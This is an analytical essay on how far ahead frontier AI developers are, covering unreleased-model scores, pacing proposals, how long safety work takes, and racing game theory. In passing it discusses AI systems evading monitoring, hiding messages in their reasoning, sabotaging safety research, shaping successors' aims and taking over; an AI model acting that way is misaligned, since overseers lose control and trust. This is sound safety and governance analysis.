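All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the missing data (Kaplan, 2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* covers the company's models since 2023, including three that the public had never used.

The scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Notes titled *Epoch AI* describe it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It has few tests in common with Epoch AI's public index, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Fable 5.2, for example, has 179.4 on Anthropic's scale and 174 on Epoch AI's. 机器之心 reported these scores from Kaplan's charts:

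| Model | Date in 2026 | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Yes | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | Yes | 174.6 |
| Anthropic internal model | August | No | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | September | No | 181.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes | 176.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Yes | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model | November | No | 186.3 |

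When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it had an internal model that scored 6.9 points higher. Its internal models had passed Fable 5.2's score between August and September, so the public was two to three months behind the company's own researchers. Anthropic's internal models improved by 3.5 points a month between August and November, and at that rate, gaining 6.9 points takes about two months. Its public models improved by 1.9 points a month between June and November, and at that rate it takes closer to four months.

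Anthropic's best internal model scored 9.9 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, a lead of about three months at the faster rate and five at the slower one. But OpenAI had a better unreleased model, whose score Anthropic did not know. If that model was as far above Astra as Anthropic's was above Fable 5.2, the lead falls to 3 points, or between one and two months. If it was 10 points above Astra, Anthropic had no lead. The comparison also slightly favours Anthropic, because the company tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with publicly available settings.

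Even the company with the most information about its own models therefore could not tell whether it was five months ahead or not ahead at all. Outsiders know even less, since two developers that release models at the same time may look level even though one has a much stronger model it hasn't released.

Unreleased models also affect the comparison with China. If Chinese companies released everything as soon as it was ready, while American companies waited two to four months, a public gap of six or seven months would mean a true gap of eight to eleven. But Chinese companies may hold models back too, in which case the public gap could be about right.

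### Comparing internal progress

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who had published the company's pretraining loss figures on 22 November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Developers can measure it long before a model is ready for release. Pachocki proposed that they use it to set common limits on how far they go before safety research catches up.

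Both companies had internal models well ahead of their public ones. Anthropic's best internal model had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These numbers can't be used to work out the gap between the two companies, because losses depend on the text used to measure them, and OpenAI measured its losses on its own private code.

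Even on the same text, loss would be a poor measure of a lead. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and do useful work. 机器之心 gives examples from OpenAI's older models, using scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

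GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, though o1 was far more capable. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points less than o3. A company that seems behind on pretraining could therefore be ahead in practice because it is better at reinforcement learning. METR also found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it had before, without a matching acceleration in its ECI scores. So there is no fixed rate for converting a difference in loss into a difference in capability, let alone into the number of months between developers.

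Kaplan also worried that companies could manipulate the figure. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it finishes pretraining. It could get a worse ECI score only by weakening its product or lying about it. This matters if the measurement determines who has to slow down, because every developer would have a reason to look less advanced than it was.

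Secrecy is the more basic obstacle. Pachocki admitted that publishing gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A company may make its rivals hurry by revealing a large lead, or lose investors and staff by revealing that it has fallen behind. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage. Within two weeks, Anthropic had published similar information, but Google had not.

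Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to accept embedded evaluators, and he would have those evaluators test internal models. If evaluators at different companies used the same tests and settings, they could measure the gap between the companies' best models directly. Each company would have to let them share the results, and its closest competitor would then learn exactly how much time that company had to spare.

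## The leads that plans assumed, set beside the measured gaps

People began planning around a lead in AI years before anyone could measure one. Between 2015 and 2018, OpenAI's founders worried about how far ahead Google was. In 2017, a small group of safety researchers tried to work out how large a lead a careful project would need.

### How OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which combines exhibits from Musk's lawsuit with emails OpenAI released. OpenAI (2024) chose its emails to defend itself against Musk, but they give the same impression of Google's strength as the court exhibits.

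The founders compared odds and resources, and none of them put Google's lead in months. Musk guessed in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's laboratories, had about 100,000 GPUs (the chips used to train AI), when OpenAI had 600. For a while OpenAI hoped to win a lead of its own. Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, and then "an overwhelming hardware advantage" through exclusive access to a new kind of chip.

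By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who worked for him at Tesla, added that Google could copy whatever OpenAI published and run it at a larger scale. Greg Brockman was more hopeful, but wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". Two months later Altman sent Musk a draft of the charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it, and Musk replied that it sounded fine.

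OpenAI therefore made its promise when one of its founders was sure it would lose. Helping the winner is a much smaller sacrifice for a company that expects to lose anyway. But OpenAI repeated the promise in a draft announcement from March 2019, when it began taking investors' money, saying it would merge with a like-minded organization even if investors got nothing.

### How far ahead a careful project had to be

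In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky compared a careful project with one that cuts every corner but has the same ideas and similar computing power. He expected the careful project to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. By that estimate, if the reckless project needs one year, the careful one needs at least six months more. If the reckless project needs four years or longer, the careful one needs at least two years more, and it has to start about that far ahead to finish first.

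In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote that November, Yudkowsky asked for a lead of at least a year over less cautious projects and called two years over everyone else "adequate". He expected a careful project to spend at least a year with a system it could not yet use safely but that anyone could make catastrophically dangerous by removing its safeguards. A rival less than a year behind would reach the same stage before the careful project had moved past it.

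His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held similar views. The introduction to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list from July 2017, specifies "more than a year of lead time", including ideas that the leader has kept to itself. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) gave no figure but wrote that the lead had to leave room for substantial safety work. It knew of no project that met all its conditions. It also expected that making most kinds of advanced AI safe afterwards would require "long, multi-year delays", so a developer that had chosen the wrong design might need much more than two years.

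Yudkowsky saw DeepMind as the obvious candidate for a two-year lead. As he understood it, Demis Hassabis had been trying to build that lead until Musk helped found OpenAI and set off an arms race. OpenAI's founders wanted to break up DeepMind's lead because they feared that Hassabis might create what Sutskever and Brockman called an "AGI dictatorship". A lead long enough to make AI safe, by Yudkowsky's estimate, would also be long enough to give one company enormous power. That risk worried OpenAI's founders more than it worried Yudkowsky, whose main concern was having enough time.

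### The table

No one kept comparable scores in those years, but the record since 2023 is fairly good. Mantell and Stewart reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and that OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI retook first place with o3 16 days later. These changes in rank are uncertain because Epoch AI's error ranges for neighbouring models overlap. A model's time at the top can also understate its maker's lead, since a company may replace its own model before any rival matches it.

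User votes also show a narrow gap. On Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By the usual chess-rating formula, the highest-rated of the four would win only about 53 percent of its contests with the lowest-rated.

The gap with China has been wider. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

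In the table, the late 2026 figure for companies is the range between the November estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI's public models. The figure for countries is Amodei's upper limit.

| Plan or expectation | Who leads whom | Lead assumed | Gap at the time | Gap in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2015–2018 | Google over OpenAI | Large, no figure | Not measured | Google about 2.6 months behind OpenAI in October |
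| Yudkowsky, 2017 | A careful project over all others | 1–2 years | Not measured | 0–4 months |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safer rival over OpenAI | No figure; rival perhaps within 2 years of AGI | Not measured | Anthropic and OpenAI roughly level |
| Karnofsky's Magma, 2022 | A careful company over all others | 6 months–2 years | About a year, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 | 0–4 months |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | United States over China | 2 years | Between 4 and 14 months | At most 6–12 months |
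| Amodei on ChinaTalk, early 2025 | United States over China | 2 years | About 4 months | At most 6–12 months |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | OpenBrain over its competitors | 3–9 months at first | About 3 months or less | 0–4 months |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | OpenBrain over DeepCent | 6 months in mid-2026, 2 months in August 2027 | About 4 months | At most 6–12 months |
| Greenblatt's Plan C, 2025 | Leading company over all others | 2–9 months | A few months | 0–4 months |
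| Greenblatt's Plan B, 2025 | United States over China | 1–3 years, partly by slowing China | About 6 months | At most 6–12 months |
| Anthropic's Appendix A, February 2026 | Anthropic over all others | "Significant", no figure | Four companies close together | 0–4 months |
| Anthropic's *2028*, 2026 | United States over China | 12–24 months by 2028 | "At least several months" | At most 6–12 months |
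| Alignment roadmap, 2026 | A responsible company over all others | 1–12 months | A few months | 0–4 months |

The comparison leaves out the race to the top, which requires only that a developer be near the frontier, and Plans A and S, which rely on an agreement instead of a lead.

### Forecasts, assumptions and requirements

A narrow gap is evidence against a forecast of a wide one, and *AI 2027* is the clearest forecast in the table. It was about right on China, which it expected to be six months behind in mid-2026. It seems to have somewhat overestimated the leading American company's lead over its nearest rival. The low end of its range was about three months, and the public lead has usually been that or less, though it briefly reached about four months in November 2026. Musk also made a forecast, that OpenAI had no chance against Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources".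 Microsoft's money brought such a change from 2019, so his forecast was never tested.

Karnofsky, Aschenbrenner and Amodei assumed a lead to explain how a developer should use it. No company currently has such a lead, but their advice would be just as good for one that was a year ahead in 2028.

That defence applies to the advice but not to every use people have made of it. A company that enters the race hoping to get ahead and then slow down is betting that it will get far enough ahead to do so. Judging by the record since early 2025, that is a poor bet, unless a few weeks or months of extra time justify adding another competitor.

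Yudkowsky's figures are for the lead time a project would need, so the narrow gap doesn't contradict them, but it makes his conclusion bleaker. He thought in 2017 that no good project existed. If he was right about the time needed, even OpenAI's year-long lead with GPT-4 only reached his minimum, and no company has come close since.

Among the company plans, only the low ends of the ranges in Greenblatt's plan and the roadmap fit the gaps measured in 2026. The two-year American leads that some plans assume are all well above any lead on record, although China has lagged by as much as 14 months, so a one-year lead has occurred. Greenblatt's Plan B is harder to judge because its lead of one to three years includes time that the United States would gain by holding China back.

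The lead that matters most to these plans is the one when AI becomes able to take over AI research, and nobody has observed it. The gap between companies may be wider by then if the best models speed up their owners' research and stay secret, or narrower if someone steals one, as in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's figure for 2028 is also untested.

### The margin in late 2026

For a company, take the error of two months and the reserve of one month from the earlier examples. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, its public lead was about 4.3 months by the usual trend, so its margin was

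4.3 − 2 − 1 = 1.3 months

Eight days later OpenAI had caught up and Anthropic had no margin. A company would need an estimated lead of four months to pause for one month, the low end of the roadmap's range, and five months to pause for two, the low end of Greenblatt's. For about a week, Anthropic could have justified the one-month pause.

The national estimate needs a larger allowance for error. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which have mostly been Chinese, were four months behind closed ones on average in 2026. It put the same gap at 8 points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year. Some comparisons suggest no gap. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5 with benchmark results that seemed to match the American frontier, but argues that those results are misleading.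 With a lead of eight months, an error of three and a reserve of one, the margin is

8 − 3 − 1 = 4 months

That is useful time, and more than any company has by itself, but it is less than the six-month pause in both Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's examples. The United States could pause for six months without falling behind only if copying supplied at least a third of China's progress (a *k* of 0.33), since 4 ÷ (1 − 0.33) is about 6. In Aschenbrenner's example, the United States would come out of its pause 18 months ahead. With its measured lead, it would come out two months behind if China copied nothing, and a government that insisted on keeping a six-month reserve could not pause at all.

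### Why developers rewrote their promises

The revisions to developers' promises came after the gap closed, as they should have if shrinking leads caused them. In that case, developers might also be expected to mention the shrinking leads. GPT-4's long lead ended in March 2024. Anthropic widened the exception in its scaling policy that October, Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals in April, the same month it took first place back from Google. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause in February 2026, and OpenAI left the assist clause out of its new principles two months later.

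The stated reasons fit less well. When Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI changed their safety frameworks, all three discussed how careful their rivals were, but none gave a figure for how close those rivals were. The argument still requires rivals to be fairly close. OpenAI gave no reason for leaving out the assist clause, and a wish to avoid concentrating power or to reassure investors before a share sale would explain the omission equally well.

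Another cause could have produced the same order of events. Over these two years models came much nearer to the capabilities that the promises covered, so the promises were about to become hard to keep. This explains Anthropic's decision of February 2026 better than the gap does. By then the leading American companies had been within a few months of one another for about a year, and the gap had changed little. But Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its newest model was still below an important threshold for AI research.

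In September 2026, Amodei's reasons for wanting slower development, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents, also concerned the models more than the gap. The AI Futures Project did give narrow leads as a reason to prefer an international agreement, but a lead twice as long would hardly have changed its preference, because it thinks safety will take many years.

The companies' positions in the race may matter as much as the distance between them, because a company that is behind has no lead to lose when it promises to give one up. OpenAI promised to step aside when it was far behind Google. In September 2023, when Anthropic was still months from matching GPT-4, it promised to pause regardless of what others did. Both companies loosened those promises or stopped repeating them after reaching the front. Google DeepMind is an exception, since it made its safeguards conditional while it was behind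 OpenAI.

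## How much time safety work needs, and what a delay buys

A margin of one to four months helps only if safety researchers can do useful work in that time. Estimates of how long they need range from almost no extra time to decades. None of these estimates is based on experience, because nobody has built a system much smarter than people, let alone made one safe. They also assume different levels of acceptable risk after the work is done.

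### From no extra time to many years

Amodei estimated in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. His point that current models are worth studying explains why an extra year is more useful now than it would have been in 2023, but not why one or two years would be enough.

Amodei says in his November essay that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds in a dice roll, and that with the right choices it can be very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not expect careful engineering and moderate caution to be enough for superintelligence.

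The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. This may sound like a flat contradiction of Amodei's September estimate, but "greatly reduce" and "very small" are different targets. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent with no extra time, and that every *h* years of safety work halve whatever risk remains. After *t* years,

risk = 40% × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

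| Time to halve the risk (*h*) | Risk after 1 extra year | Risk after 2 extra years | Time to reach 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 2.5% | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 20% | 10% | 5.3 years |
| 2 years | 28% | 20% | 10.6 years |
| 5 years | 35% | 30% | 26.6 years |

If the risk halves every two years, two extra years help a great deal, but reaching 1 percent still takes about as long as Plan A. Amodei and the AI Futures Project could then both be right about September's claim. November's claim is harder to reconcile with a short delay, since a year or two makes the risk very small only if the risk halves every few months. The formula may also be too optimistic, because if researchers solve the easy problems first, the last few percentage points will take longer than it implies.

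Greenblatt estimates takeover risk at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, but these are judgments about whole situations, and nobody can extract the value of a month from them. If Plan A's ten years were the only difference between the two, the risk would halve about every three years. But Plan A also includes heavy spending on safety and strong international cooperation, so time alone would have to reduce risk more slowly than that. His plans do show how standards fall as time runs short. Under Plan C, a company would aim for a quick handoff to AI systems that might be "janky".

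At the other end, some people expect safety work to keep up with capabilities without much extra time. *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes* makes this case for methods that would add little to the cost of building a system. The post treats criticisms of these plans, such as the worry that an AI might misreport its train of thought or hide messages in it, as reasons the plans could fail, but not as reasons to expect failure. It also concedes that having good plans might give people an excuse to develop AI at full speed, which would be disastrous if the plans didn't work well enough.

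That concession weakens the case for going without a lead. Even a method that takes few resources to use needs testing, and if it fails, the developer needs time to find another. Each model may help align the next, which would speed up alignment work along with everything else. But AI may turn out to be much better at improving capabilities, where researchers can use benchmarks to check whether an idea worked, than at alignment research, where success is harder to recognise.

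Developers can also reduce the risk somewhat without delay. In Gan's simulations, moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts a 25 percent chance of catastrophe to 14 percent, but a 75 percent chance only to 51 percent. The results depend on how productive he assumes safety research to be, but they suggest that extra computing power is a poor substitute for time if the problem is hard.

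### Early months and late months

The alignment roadmap for Plan C saves most of a company's lead for late in development, when AI can help more with safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people who are already alive, all of whom will eventually die if nothing changes. In many versions of his models, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

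As a simplified example, suppose that 1 percent of the people now alive die each year, and that a good outcome from AI would save them. Waiting a year is then worth it if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than about one percentage point. A year of safety work could easily do that if the models are nearly finished, but may not if they are still weak.

With a 40 percent risk that halves every two years, waiting passes this test for about seven years. Even if the risk halves every six months, waiting passes for about two and a half years. Bostrom's models also count the better lives people would have after a good outcome, so people lose more by waiting. Anyone who also cares about future generations would wait longer. *full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom's paper and to one by Amodei, interprets both as arguments for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present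 circumstances.

The case for late months also tends to overstate how much work they contain. People have to check what the AI produces, and they don't get faster when it does. If a fifth of safety research consists of checking that people do at their usual speed, and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, the whole goes

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/*s*)

times as fast.

| AI speed-up of the rest (*s*) | Speed-up if no human checking is needed | Speed-up if a fifth is human checking |
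|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 4.4 |

A three-month pause with tenfold AI help then provides about eleven months of work, compared with thirty in the simpler calculation. Pausing later still gets more work done per month, but most of that gain has been reached by the time AI is ten times as fast. This supports the roadmap's advice not to go far past the threshold before pausing.

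Late months are also more dangerous, because a system that can do most of the safety research can also sabotage it. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a limit beyond which a developer's controls either stop working or become too burdensome for the useful work they allow. Some risk remains below that limit. If each month with such systems carried a 2 percent chance of losing control, a three-month pause would add about 6 percentage points of risk, and the research would have to remove more than that to be worthwhile. In Gan's model, too, slower capability research gives safety knowledge time to grow but leaves the world exposed for longer at each capability level.

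Testing may also take longer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that short tests are likely to miss some problems in stronger models, such as behaviour that appears only in swarms of agents, on very long tasks or when a model has a memory. It proposes a minimum test period of 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90. A single 90-day test would use up a company's entire three-month margin, leaving no time to fix the problems it found.

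The argument for waiting works for research that AI can do and people can check quickly. It is much weaker for security upgrades and long trials, which should start early because they take a fairly fixed amount of time. A developer that saves its whole lead for the end may have plenty of research but no time to test it.

### Why a six-week delay can cost two days

Early delays have their own weakness, because research continues in the meantime and the postponed training run can then use all the better algorithms at once. annawang calls this an algorithmic overhang, and so would let training continue while a new model is waiting to be tested.

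Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as delaying the time at which AIs of a given capability are developed. By that definition, a company can postpone training for weeks and hardly pace at all. According to the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

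*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest takeoff model to estimate how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives. The model simulates a takeoff, the period in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. The table shows the results alongside Lifland's estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
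|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in the two middle columns) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

These numbers are small mostly because of what researchers can still use during a delay. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a measure slows development only if it reduces an input, such as computing power or human and AI labour, or adds a safeguard that makes the inputs less productive. Postponing one training run does little of either. Gould and Bostock explain that during a waiting period, researchers use the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

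A formula of Greenblatt's shows roughly how this works. It is separate from the AI Futures Project's model and much simpler. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

where labour includes work done by AI. Suppose that without the new model a company has 10 percent less research labour. Progress falls to 0.9^0.55, or about 94 percent of its former speed, and over six weeks the company loses 2.4 days. The 10 percent is invented, but any plausible figure gives a delay of days, because the company loses only the difference between its old model and its new one.

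In Gould and Bostock's results, a waiting period causes a final delay more than twice as long as the wait, because the losses build up from one model to the next.

All these figures are uncertain, and a real waiting period might achieve less. A company could evade it by running the new model on chips that nobody monitors, so Lifland wants auditors to verify how companies use their computing power.

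The modelling also doesn't cover everything Anthropic is doing. RogerDearnaley notes in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment. By Greenblatt's formula, if it moved a tenth of its research labour, it would lose about 20 days of progress a year, several times as much as from the postponed run.

### What it would take to gain a year

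Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's present proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. If the ratio of delay to wait in their 60-day result held for longer waits, a one-year delay would need a wait of nearly six months. Lifland and colleagues have suggested letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which at the same ratio would delay superintelligence by about 19 months. These figures extrapolate far beyond 60 days, and the ratio is already lower at 60 days than at 14. Still, they suggest that Amodei has chosen the right kind of rule for his purpose but set the wait several times too short, though he would let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

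A cap on computing power acts faster. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64 percent for this research. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar delay, since (15 ÷ 64)^0.45 is about 0.52, and a company working at roughly half speed needs almost two years to make one year's progress. The real effect could be larger, because AI systems doing research run on the same chips, so the cap could also reduce how many of them the company can run.

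Larsen and Dean think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something more durable, such as Plan A. They are not very confident in the details.

How well a cap works compared with a waiting period depends on what has driven progress. METR attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that this figure leaves out the computing power a company would add to test its researchers' extra ideas, and that including it brings AI's share below half. If so, restricting chips would slow research more, and restricting AI would slow it less, than METR's figure implies. elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, the cap for its immediate effect and the waiting period for the longer term.

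Besides adding time, the waiting periods in Amodei's rule would give safety researchers the strongest system to themselves for two or three months at a time, because a company could still study its newest model and have it help with safety research. Lifland and colleagues add that keeping new models out of AI research delays when those models could sabotage that research or shape their successors to share their aims.

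### Measuring the time that safety takes

Capability researchers can say roughly how long it takes to gain ten points on an index, but safety researchers have no comparable figure, which is why one well-informed person can ask for a year and another for a decade. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits that would last until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who quote him in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider his limits useful but weaker than other ways of slowing down. The milestone may be the more valuable half of the proposal, because once developers have agreed on one, they can time how long it takes to reach.

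One way to start measuring how much time safety work needs would be to have one team train a hidden fault into a model, time how long another team takes to find and remove it, and repeat the exercise with each new generation. If the time fell from 60 days to 40 and then 25 as models improved, that would be evidence that safety work can keep up. If it rose to 90 and then 150, a lead of a few months would soon be too short to fix even one serious problem. Falling times would be weaker evidence than rising ones, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones and a capable model might recognise the exercise.

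Developers don't need to wait for such results before setting aside computing power for safety. In Gan's model, they lose little by committing a fixed share before anyone knows how well the safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities.

Anthropic could provide an early measurement itself, since it delayed its training run to reach "a higher standard of alignment and security". If it publishes that standard and the date it met each part, other developers will be able to see what the six-week delay achieved.

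## What models of racing predict a leader will do

A developer that wins the race gets most of the reward, but everyone suffers if its AI causes a disaster. A leader may therefore keep racing even when slowing down would make the world safer. Economists and political scientists study the choice of whether to slow down as a game in which each developer does what is best for itself, given what it expects the others to do.

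### The basic model

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each decides how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. The fastest team wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ* |
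| *µ* | The highest possible capability; when it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners |
| *s* | The safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *c* − *s* | The team's score; the highest score wins |
| 1 − *s* | The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster |
| *e* | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1 |
| Δ | The gap in capability between the best team and the second best |

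A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. It would then get a payoff of just under *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

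*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

### A wide gap and a narrow gap

Take two teams with an enmity of 0.8:

| Gap | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Wide (Δ = 0.6) | 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 | 25% |
| Narrow (Δ = 0.1) | 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 | 87.5% |

With the wide gap, if the leader chooses a safety of 0.75, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.15 to win. It has no reason to do this, because it gets 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 by letting the leader win. If the leader chose a safety of 0.9 instead, the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.18 it would get by losing.

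In this model, the leader does use its lead to be careful. It even gives up more speed (0.75) than its advantage (0.6), because it can rely on the follower to fear disaster too. When the gap is narrow, the leader is just as willing to be careful but can slow down much less.

The model doesn't measure time, but one can convert its gaps to months by assuming how long complete safety would take. If it takes ten months, the two gaps are leads of six months and one month. If it takes two years, as Yudkowsky once thought it might, a four-month lead is a gap of only 0.17, and the leader's chance of causing a disaster is 79 percent. The leader can use up its lead this freely only because it knows exactly how big the lead is and so needs no reserve.

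### More teams, more hostility and more information

Adding teams narrows the average gap between the best two, which is *µ*/(*n* + 1). Greater enmity makes the follower more willing to gamble, so the leader has to be less careful to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, which choose a safety of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), and for teams that don't know even that, which choose *µ*/(*en*). In both cases safety cannot go above 1. With *µ* at 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

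| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.8 | Five teams, *e* = 0.8 | Two teams, *e* = 0.4 | Five teams, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 70% | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners, and so will a leader that knows its rival is close behind. If skill matters a great deal and enmity is at its highest (*µ* = 3 and *e* = 1), telling two teams about each other doubles the risk, from 15 to 30 percent. This seems to be a reason against publishing scores as Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2026, since the scores may have shown each company how close the other was.

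Halving enmity cuts the risk in every row, and enmity is easier to change than the technology. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study an agreement to share the winnings. If companies sign before anyone is clearly ahead, the agreement can in theory guarantee complete safety and leave them all better off.

### When the fastest developer can lose

Research involves luck, so the team with the highest score may not win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave a developer that is ahead of its rival by a score of *d* a winning chance of

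1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is how decisive the race is. If *d* is 0.2, the chance is 73 percent when *m* is 5 and 98 percent when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. It also changes how information affects safety. In the main example, once *m* falls below about 6, the race is safer if both sides know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Close rivals still cut corners, but to a lesser degree, and a follower that knows it is far behind may stop trying. Enmity never makes the race safer, whatever the two sides know.

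A false belief about who is ahead can be dangerous too, because a leader that wrongly thinks it is behind won't use its lead to work on safety. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles, and the US Air Force thought America was far behind. The United States built missiles in a hurry, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four.

### A follower with little to lose

In the basic model, a wide gap makes everyone safer because the follower gives up and only the leader can cause a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), the follower can cause one too. In this model, two countries learn about a technology over time. At each point, a country can use the most powerful version it has, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

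A simplified case shows why the follower might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it uses its best version now, it has a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster. With payoffs of 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for disaster, gambling is worthwhile when

*e* > *d* ÷ (*w* + *d*)

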